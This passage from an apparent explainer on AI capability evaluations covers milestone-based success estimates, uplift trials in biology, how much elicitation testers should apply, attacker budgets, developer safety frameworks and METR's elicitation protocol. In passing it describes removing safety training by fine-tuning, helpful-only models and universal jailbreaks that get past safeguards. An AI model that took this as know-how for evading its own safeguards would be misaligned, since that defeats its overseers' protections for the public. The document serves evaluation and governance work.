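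Small error rates matter more in longer tasks. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, by testing a random sample of steps and assuming all earlier ones were correct. This works for the puzzle because the correct position before every step is known. The method is harder to apply to attacks and research projects, which rarely have a single correct state at each stage.

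Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the agent does as well from the prepared starting points as it would after completing the earlier steps itself. The table shows how far off the answer can be when that isn't true. In each case, the agent would have an 80% success rate on every step when tested from prepared starting points.

| What happens in a full run | Chance of completing all five steps |
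|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 33% |
| The agent either understands the system or doesn't, and this decides every step | 80% |
| The agent notices a failed step and can retry it once | 82% |
| The agent's own earlier work is untidy, so its success rate falls to 60% after the first step | 10% |

Evaluators can reduce the second and fourth problems by starting later steps from the agent's own successful runs instead of from a human solution. Højmark and colleagues did this, and when they required every intermediate answer in the right order, the milestone estimates closely matched the success rates in full runs.

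When only the final answer was graded, the milestone-based estimates of the success rate were too low, and on seven of the ten tasks the actual rate lay outside the 97.5% confidence interval. In a task that sent the agent through a series of folders and puzzles, the milestone-based estimate was 39%, but the agent succeeded in 79% of full runs. Agents can skip a milestone, reach them out of order or find another route, and the calculation counts all of these as failures. This is a serious fault in a safety test because an attacker cares only about the final result.

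### When every milestone run fails

In the Gemini tests, all ten attempts at each of four milestones failed. From these results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%. Each try at one milestone counts as one attempt.

The value of a hint or partial solution depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the record covers at least 169 attempts. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, the record covers only 10. To see why, suppose the chance of success is the same at all four milestones. Forty failures in a row are compatible with a chance of up to 8.8%, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 1/40. At 8.8%, four successes in a row would happen about once in 16,600 tries. An agent that keeps its progress needs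 only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between.

Many real tasks let an agent keep its progress. An email account it has created still exists if the next step fails, and a person can save the agent's work and restart from there. Forty failed runs are therefore only weak evidence that someone who can keep trying would fail.

Even these limits assume that there is no other route to the goal, that no shared cause links the attempts, and that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point. We can't check the last assumption against the Gemini agents' failed runs, because the agents never passed a milestone in that task without help and so never reached a later state on their own.

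## How much help should people get in uplift studies?

In the milestone tests, a person sometimes chose the model's next action. In an uplift study, the person does the whole task and the model only advises. Researchers assign people at random to the model group or the comparison group, which makes the two alike on average, so a large gap in their results is probably due to the model. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, researchers can report the gap in two ways:

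uplift as a difference = p₁ − p₀

uplift as a ratio = p₁ / p₀

A rise in success rate from 1% to 3% is a ratio of 3 but a difference of 2 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 70% is a ratio of 1.4 but a difference of 20 points. The success rate without the model also limits how high the ratio can go. If 55% of people succeed without the model, even perfect results with it would give a ratio of only 1.8.

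Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with models, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

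### What both groups should get

Suppose the company with the test on software faults runs an uplift study with people who have never used the software. It splits them into four groups and counts the faults each group finds.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Internet and the manual | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The model adds 20 points for people who have only the internet, and 5 points for people who already have the manual. Both results are correct, but they measure uplift over different resources. A company that gave the manual only to the people with the model would compare 50% with 20% and report an uplift of 30 points, even though the manual alone accounts for 25 of them.

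Something like this may have happened in a long virology problem that Zhang and colleagues set. Both groups received the key research paper, and people without models scored slightly higher (58.2%) than people with them (53.4%). People with models did better on the seven other sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving people the paper removed the need to search the literature, so the models could help less. The evidence is weak because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

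Time limits also affect what a study measures. A one-afternoon study mostly measures how much the model speeds people up, while over two months people without it may catch up. Unequal time can also distort a comparison with experts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 27.7% on a virology troubleshooting test and experts without them scored 22.2%, but the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. Novices without models also had up to 90 minutes and scored only 5.1%, so time can't explain the whole gain for novices with models, but it may explain their lead over the experts.

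Practice and prompt examples are harder to equalise, because people without a model can't use a prompt, though they can use the facts in it. If a sample prompt includes an instruction to check whether the software's cache is out of date, anyone who reads it learns that the cache is worth checking. The researchers should either remove such facts from the sample or give them to the comparison group as a checklist.

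Even "internet only" needs a definition, since search engines now show answers written by AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees described comparison groups ranging from basic internet search to help from human experts. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, because people in the comparison group can open a chatbot more easily than patients can get an experimental drug. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses the model and benefits fully, a true uplift of 20 points would be measured as 15.

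A comparison group with no AI may also become unrealistic. *Cyborg evals* quotes a METR survey from February 2026 in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they were withholding some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The tasks left in such a study may be the ones where AI helps least. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use the next generation of models with people who use the current one. This measures what a new release adds, but small gains over several releases could add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. Researchers can guard against missing it by keeping a third group without AI for as long as they can recruit one.

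### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

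Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models. It covered prompting, images, documents and false answers, and its examples didn't come from the study's tasks. Because both groups took the course, it can't explain a difference between them.

Both groups also had safety training, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 76 people in the comparison group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The 77 people in the model group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous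 requests. Neither group was allowed to study the tasks at home.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the model could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

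Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had also predicted higher rates than the trial found, 27% with models and 12% without.

Growing cells showed the clearest sign of uplift. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and significant. But leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created, so this comparison is weaker evidence. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

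After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, because each task alone had too few successes. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The estimate applies to a single hypothetical task, not the whole sequence, and its upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.

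The model group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches step five must have passed steps one to four, and a few people who got an early start could raise the group's figures at many steps. The separate analysis of how far each person got avoids this problem. It gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that models helped on each of the four tasks it covered.

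### Weak models or unskilled users?

The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped, but they evidently didn't enable most novices to do the work. Either the models could give little help with these tasks, or the participants didn't get the help the models could have given.

Several observations support the first explanation. Laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but didn't get the list right any earlier. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

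Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The researchers found no image uploads from 40% of participants, though the share who never uploaded one may be lower because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude. Uploading images might have helped participants find out what had gone wrong with an experiment. Hong and colleagues think effective use may require more prompting skill than participants gained from four hours of training and their own practice.

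People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. The models could still have helped, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions. If the models helped some of them succeed, heavy users could end up with the same success rate as people who never got stuck.

Researchers could learn more from the existing transcripts by having an expert put the participants' questions about DNA to the same models again, with careful prompts and all the relevant files. If the answers were now right, the participants had asked badly; otherwise, the models were the obstacle. This would cost far less than another trial, but it only works for questions whose answers someone can check on paper.

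Computer-based tasks allow a more direct check, because the model can attempt them alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 49.2% alone on a molecular biology test, while novices who could use several leading models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. The comparison slightly favours the models, since participants couldn't know in advance which one would do best. Still, the 24-point gap on the molecular biology test suggests that participants left much of the models' ability unused. About 83% of participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

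Deferring to the models worked there because their answers were usually better than the participants' own. It would have worked poorly on Hong and colleagues' DNA task, where the models were often wrong.

### Adding a group of skilled users

A trial with only two groups can't show whether low uplift comes from a weak model or from unskilled users. A third group could help distinguish them if it had the model and either much more training in using it or prompts written by an expert.

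| Untrained users compared with internet only | Trained users compared with internet only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | No gain | The model adds little, or the training failed |
| No gain | Clear gain | The model can help, but most people don't draw it out |
| Some gain | Larger gain | The model helps, and skill increases the benefit |
| Some gain | Same gain | Extra training of this kind adds little |

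The first row remains ambiguous unless the researchers check that the training worked. They could give both model groups a separate exercise on which skilled users are known to do better. If the trained group does no better on that exercise either, its failure to do better on the main task is weak evidence about the model.

The researchers should assign the training at random instead of recruiting people who already use models well. Experienced users may also be better at science or more persistent, which would help them even without a model. The length of the training matters too, because a one-day course can't show what people could do after months of practice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked at an AI company, expected complete beginners to show little uplift but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools.

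Prepared prompts are quicker to provide than six months of practice, but the expert may put part of the solution into them, as with a hint given directly to a model. To find out how much of the gain comes from such content, the study would need a fourth group that gets the expert's advice on paper and has no model.

Each added group costs participants. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

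n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 people per group, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430. Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77 people. A third group of the same size would have shown a difference in the core sequence only if training had a very large effect. Choosing tasks that about half of the participants can complete, or scoring partial progress, would make better use of the same number of people.

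One of the trial's organisers reports that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026). He considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so it is cheap to let the same participants use another model, but not to add a new group with its own training.

### How the trials compare

Earlier studies mostly asked people to write plans or answer questions. In 2024, the research institute RAND had 36 people of varying expertise plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two public chatbots. The chatbots made no significant difference. Plans made with one scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. Refusals hindered participants, so the result partly reflects the chatbots' safeguards.

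In the same year, OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists' larger gain would fit the idea that people need some knowledge to use a model's answers, but it could also be chance.

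Anthropic's 2025 trials found more uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that novices showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a later trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports another significant gain for biologists, although none of their plans was fully viable.

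The only other wet-lab study here is a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet, others with the internet alone. The pilot was too small to give a significant result.

| Study | Participants | Help for both groups | Extra help for the model group | Result |
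|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 of mixed expertise | Internet | One of two public chatbots | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Internet | GPT-4, including a version with fewer refusals | +0.88 and +0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Internet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.97 times the score |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Internet, laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | Too small to tell |
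| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Internet, laboratory, four-hour course on models | Models from three developers, no safety classifiers | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet, and the key paper for one task | A choice of several leading models | Over 17% with models, about 5% without |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Internet | Anthropic's models | 0.64 of the marks with models, 0.37 without |

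Results are higher for later models and for tasks done on a computer, but the table can't show which matters more. The studies also differ in participants, time limits and scoring, and some reports omit these details. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan.

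The two 2026 studies of novices are the most comparable because both took place around mid-2025 with many of the same models. Zhang and colleagues found an accuracy ratio of about 3.4 on computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. This suggests that models help novices much less with carrying out a task than with knowing what to do. However, some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

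### Why a high automated score doesn't establish uplift

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use o3 but still rarely completed the core tasks. An automated test supplies a clear question in technical language, and often a list of possible answers. It doesn't measure whether a novice at a laboratory bench can notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the model's answer and carry out the advice by hand.

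The comparison group matters too. Hong and colleagues expected people without a teacher to find growing cells difficult, but 55.3% of the internet group managed it, which left less room for a model to help, however well it scored.

A low automated score doesn't rule out uplift either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 27.8% with help from models, while the best model scored 21.1% alone. Some participants found questions from the exam online, which could have inflated their scores. But people can also check sources, compare several models and reject implausible answers, which doesn't happen when a model answers once.

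### Why old trials don't bound newer models

Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models, users and tools of mid-2025. Four frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR, and participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because errors with DNA sequences held participants back and newer biology software makes fewer of them.

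Uplift can change even if the model doesn't, because users gain experience and other companies build tools that make the model easier to use. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguishes how well people use a model today from how well they might use it a few years after release. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters needs to know about later use, but a trial before release measures only current use. Training a third group of participants gives some idea of how much uplift could grow as people become more skilled.

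An online model can also change during a trial. An interviewee running a cybersecurity study saw a model begin to refuse more requests after an update. If all participants get the update at the same time, the trial still measures the effect of access, but to a product that changed during the trial. Developers can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

A repeat of the trial could change estimates of risk considerably. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a trial found a fivefold uplift. The organiser writing for METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using automated tests for models released in between. The plan depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later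 trial finds more uplift than expected, so, as he acknowledges, it doesn't work for releases that can't be undone, such as open-weight models.

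## How much help would a real attacker have?

In the invented test on software faults, the model's score ranged from 31 with the questions alone to 67 after fine-tuning, and the company has to decide which score to compare with its threshold of 50. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say testers should help the model about as much as the people who might misuse it could, and Anthropic took much the same position in earlier versions of its policy.

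By that standard, 58 is the relevant score for a weak attacker, who can still download the manual. For an attacker who can train the model, 67 is closer, but it may also be too low because the company never gave the trained model the manual.

### From an attacker to a budget

Testers can't act on the phrase "a motivated attacker" until they specify which resources the attacker has and how much of each. The table does this for two very different attackers.

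| Resource | Novice using a chat service | Funded group with the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts, files and the tools that the service offers | Full control, including further training |
| Data | Public documents and solved examples | The same, plus demonstrations from its own experts |
| Expertise | Can copy other people's prompts but often can't judge the answers | Specialists who can check answers and correct mistakes |
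| Money | A subscription | Enough for many training runs |
| Time | Until the service blocks the account | Unlimited |
| Later methods | Those that appear while the model remains available | All that ever appear |

To represent the novice, testers should let the model use public documents and ordinary tools but shouldn't fine-tune it on expert demonstrations. They should still use a helpful-only version, because once one skilled person finds a jailbreak, novices can copy it. When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it said its main concern about people with basic technical training seeking weapons was that large numbers of users would reach an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects, than through theft of the model.

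A novice may write bad prompts but can use any that an expert has posted online, so testers should try expert prompts even when estimating what a novice could do. But they shouldn't let an expert correct the model mid-task, because a novice can't get that help from a published prompt.

With money and time, the funded group can also make thousands of attempts on its own computers, and its specialists can recognise a rare success. A novice who tried this on a chat service might lose the account before succeeding, and might not know which answer was right.

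The difference between the two attackers shrinks if the developer publishes the parameters. A skilled group can then fine-tune the model and post its version online, and the novice only has to download it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore lists releasing a model's parameters, or letting customers fine-tune it, as changes that can lead the company to retest an existing model.

Developers already describe some of the attackers they are concerned about when they set capability thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns people with a basic relevant technical background, while its Critical threshold includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and another for well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars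 and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities.

A model that succeeds only when a specialist picks out its good answers might be below the threshold for novices but above the threshold for a team that includes a specialist. Testers therefore need at least two runs with different amounts of help, and should compare each with its own threshold. The run with less help matters most for Anthropic's existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic says mainly address attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise.

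Some thresholds don't involve an outside attacker. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The relevant help is whatever Anthropic would give a model doing that work, including its internal code, documents and computing power. Testers who matched the resources of a criminal group would give the model far too little help.

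### When should testers go beyond the attacker?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that a motivated bad actor may put in much more effort than a developer's own testers, but they think always exceeding that effort would probably be too conservative. When they test safeguards, they make up for the gap in effort by giving the testers advantages an attacker wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

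Testers measuring a model's abilities can use a helpful-only version, which saves them the months an attacker might need to get around refusals. They can also use demonstrations from a stronger model to replace many hours of an attacker's work. A small team can therefore approximate a much larger effort in fewer hours.

Testers have to limit how much help they give the model, though, because with enough data and computing power they could train almost any model to cross the threshold. An attacker with those resources could also start from a different model, so withholding the tested one would offer little protection.

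The argument for exceeding the attacker's effort is strongest when the developer can't take the model back. Let M(t) be the set of methods that are public at time t, and b the attacker's budget. With the notation used for the elicitation gap, the best score the attacker can reach is

A(t) = max S(m, b), over all methods m in M(t)

People don't forget old methods when new ones appear, so for a fixed budget A(t) can rise but not fall. Even if testers match the attacker perfectly on release day, they measure only A(0).

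Suppose A(0) is 45, the threshold is 50 and new methods add 2 points every six months. The attacker reaches the threshold after 15 months. A developer that offers the model online and retests it every six months would measure 47, 49 and then 51. It would discover at 18 months, three months late, that the score had passed the threshold, and could still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that had published the parameters could discover this too, but could do nothing about it. After five years, the model would score 65.

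Testers can't try methods that nobody has invented, but they can use a larger budget, better data or unpublished techniques as a substitute. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by using a training system that was probably better than most attackers'. The substitute is imperfect because a new scaffold may bring out something that extra training doesn't. Still, a sensible policy would match attackers' current effort when testing models the developer can withdraw and exceed it for models it can't. Shah and colleagues' concern about being too conservative is stronger for models that can be withdrawn, because the developer will have another chance to test them.

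### What developers have promised

OpenAI's framework commits the company to approximating the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. Its testers therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should add if OpenAI plans to release the model's parameters. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on capability and promises to reassess its tests as elicitation methods improve.

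None of this specifies how many demonstrations, staff hours or GPU-hours the testers should use. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the framework for not discussing the details of the capability tests. The framework's wording may also change soon. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

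Anthropic once set an amount in the first version of its policy, from 2023, which counted a model as dangerous if it could reach certain abilities after extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. The extra work meant using the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts. Anthropic expected that 1% would almost certainly be enough to remove the model's safety training.

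A percentage of training cost is easy to check, but it doesn't reflect the attacker's resources. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% of the estimated $4.2 million training cost would be $42,000. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, about 24 times as much. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 1% would be $10 million, which is more than many attackers could raise. The rule would therefore require too little work on cheap models and possibly too much on expensive ones.

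In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required researchers to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to consider scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and at minimum to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse.

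Under that version, Anthropic was also to run new tests once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, and to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round. Anthropic allowed some headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through its fine-tuning service in the following months, but warned that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

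The July 2026 version has no comparable standard for elicitation. Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case that its models are risky, and to reporting its tests and their results. It says it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders therefore have a weaker commitment to hold Anthropic to, though its testers may not be doing any less than before.

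| Source | Standard for elicitation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Best techniques it knows of | Under 1% of total training cost |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None, though it must report its tests and results | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full capability that the assumed attacker could extract | None |
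| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Effort comparable to a motivated bad actor's | None, "open question" |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also holds the companies that sign it to the attacker standard. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, so for these companies the standard is more than a voluntary promise. OpenAI publicly summarizes how it meets the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says should be read alongside the Preparedness Framework.

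Vague commitments are common across these policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's 2025 policy scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure whether a commitment is present in the policy, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

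### The attacker's budget is a guess

Nobody knows exactly what resources future attackers will have. A company that assumes a budget of $100,000 may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and it has a reason to choose a low figure if it wants to release the model. Critics could reasonably say that the amount of testing is still arbitrary, and that matching it to an imagined attacker only makes it look principled.

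A team that stops after two weeks and 200 demonstrations has assumed, even if it doesn't say so, that an attacker would get little further with more time or demonstrations. If the company writes down its assumptions, a security expert can object that criminal groups have larger budgets, or that a public collection now contains 5,000 solved cases. The company can then rerun the test with the new figure. It should record the assumptions before testing, so that it can't assume a weaker attacker after seeing a high score.

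The company can make its conclusion depend less on the guess by testing at several budgets. In the software test, the model crosses the threshold of 50 with a free manual, so the attacker's budget doesn't matter. Suppose another model scores 35 with the manual, 42 after $10,000 of training, 48 after $100,000 and 53 after $1 million. The decision then depends on whether an attacker could spend somewhere between $100,000 and $1 million. That is still a matter of judgement, but it is a much narrower question than how capable a "realistic attacker" is. The $1 million figure is also only an upper limit, because an attacker with better methods might reach 50 for less.

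Anthropic's experience shows a benefit and a drawback of definite rules. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its tests fell short of the first version because they left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, but it could identify the lapse because it had promised to use its best techniques. The same version required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this schedule encouraged rushed elicitation, so it extended the interval to six months.

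A company could keep the benefit without the drawback by putting the general standard in its policy and the amounts in its report on each model. It can then change the amounts as prices fall and methods improve, and readers can compare them across models. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies revise their policies without listing the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish a justified update from a weaker commitment. The same would apply to the amounts, so a company that cuts its fine-tuning budget from 10,000 GPU-hours to 1,000 should explain why.

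### What outsiders need to know

To check whether testers gave the model as much help as a real attacker would, readers need to know what the testers assumed about the attacker and what they did. The table compares vague descriptions with checkable ones, using invented figures for the software test.

| Item | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "A realistic attacker" | Five people, one of them a security expert, with the model's parameters, $100,000 and six months |
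| Model | "A version with fewer refusals" | A helpful-only copy that refused 2 of the 100 questions |
| Documents | "Relevant references" | The full manual, which contains 22 of the fixes word for word |
| Fine-tuning | "Trained on similar tasks" | 200 demonstrations by the company's engineers, three passes, 400 GPU-hours |
| Attempts | "Several" | Eight per question, with a program choosing the answer |
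| Search for better methods | "Extensive" | 40 prompts and 120 staff hours on the development set, with the last 40 hours adding 1 point |

The last row helps readers judge whether more work would have raised the score. If the final 40 hours had added 10 points instead of 1, the testers would probably have stopped too early, even if they had used up the attacker's assumed budget. A company can publish the number of demonstrations and GPU-hours while keeping the demonstrations secret, because an attacker learns almost nothing from those numbers.

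Existing disclosure commitments don't require this much. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each risk category and the reasons for its decision, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to disclose each redaction. It requires an outside review if the redactions would prevent a reader from meaningfully assessing its conclusions, but only for models that have reached its threshold for automated AI research. That requirement also doesn't apply if the testers never wrote down how much fine-tuning they did, because there is nothing to redact.

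California's SB-53 could make companies' safety frameworks more specific, or less. Stelling and colleagues note that it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it isn't clear what counts as one. A developer that promises 400 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and does 40 has plainly broken its promise, but one that promises to match realistic attackers can defend almost any amount. The threat of fines could therefore encourage companies to stay vague. Regulators could avoid this by requiring companies to report the amounts they used, without setting a minimum.

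## How can the remaining elicitation gap be bounded?

Even if a company publishes every staff hour and GPU-hour behind a low score, readers won't know how high the score would have gone with other kinds of help. One success can show that a model has an ability, but testers can treat a failure as an upper bound only if they assume that the tasks represent the dangerous work, they ran enough tasks, attackers have no better method, and the model used its full ability.

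The assumption about methods has often been wrong. According to *We need a science of evals*, new prompting techniques, such as asking models to reason step by step, kept raising scores, which made it hard to know whether any negative result would hold when the next technique appeared. METR had a similar problem when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on autonomy and AI research tasks. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR couldn't confidently put an upper bound on either model's capabilities.

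### METR's protocol

METR's 2024 guidelines are meant to estimate what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without requiring testers to do all of that work. Testers do some elicitation, then judge from the remaining failures how much more the model could gain.

The testers start with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long to fit in its context. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, they use the one that scores highest.

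The testers then run the model on the development set, read the failed runs and classify the cause of each failure as spurious, real or a trade-off. Spurious causes include refusing a task and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget left. Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept is a real cause. Running out of budget by checking every step is a trade-off, because telling the agent to hurry may lead to careless mistakes on other tasks.

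| Cause of failure | What testers do on the development set | What they do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or work around every case | Fix it and rerun, correct the step and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Try to remove it with training or better software | Count the run as a failure |
| Trade-off | Look for a fix that doesn't overfit | Count what remains as a failure, or treat it as spurious |

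The testers repeat this until they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed all the other major causes of failure, or the five most important ones if new causes keep appearing. They run the held-out test only after that. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that the rules allow the testers to leave each remaining failure unresolved.

Finally, the testers write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR deliberately doesn't ask them to rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. They only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce such a gain. Attackers can also try 100 strategies, so the declaration doesn't cover improvements they might find by luck.

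METR had not validated the protocol when it published it, and its later work on GPT-4o shows how much the score can depend on how testers classify failures. About half of the failures METR classified in that work were spurious. Suppose a model gets 42 of 100 tasks right and testers classify 30 of its 58 failures as spurious. If they count all 30 as successes, the score is 72. If they repair and rerun them, and 4 in 10 repairs succeed, as in METR's small experiment, the score is 54. If they instead classify all 30 as real failures, the score stays at 42.

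Of these figures, 72 is the safest to use as a bound, but it is probably well above what repairs could achieve. In METR's experiment, removing one mistake exposed another, and half of the runs that still failed after the repair failed because the agent got stuck repeating an action.

### Checks for overfitting and leaked answers

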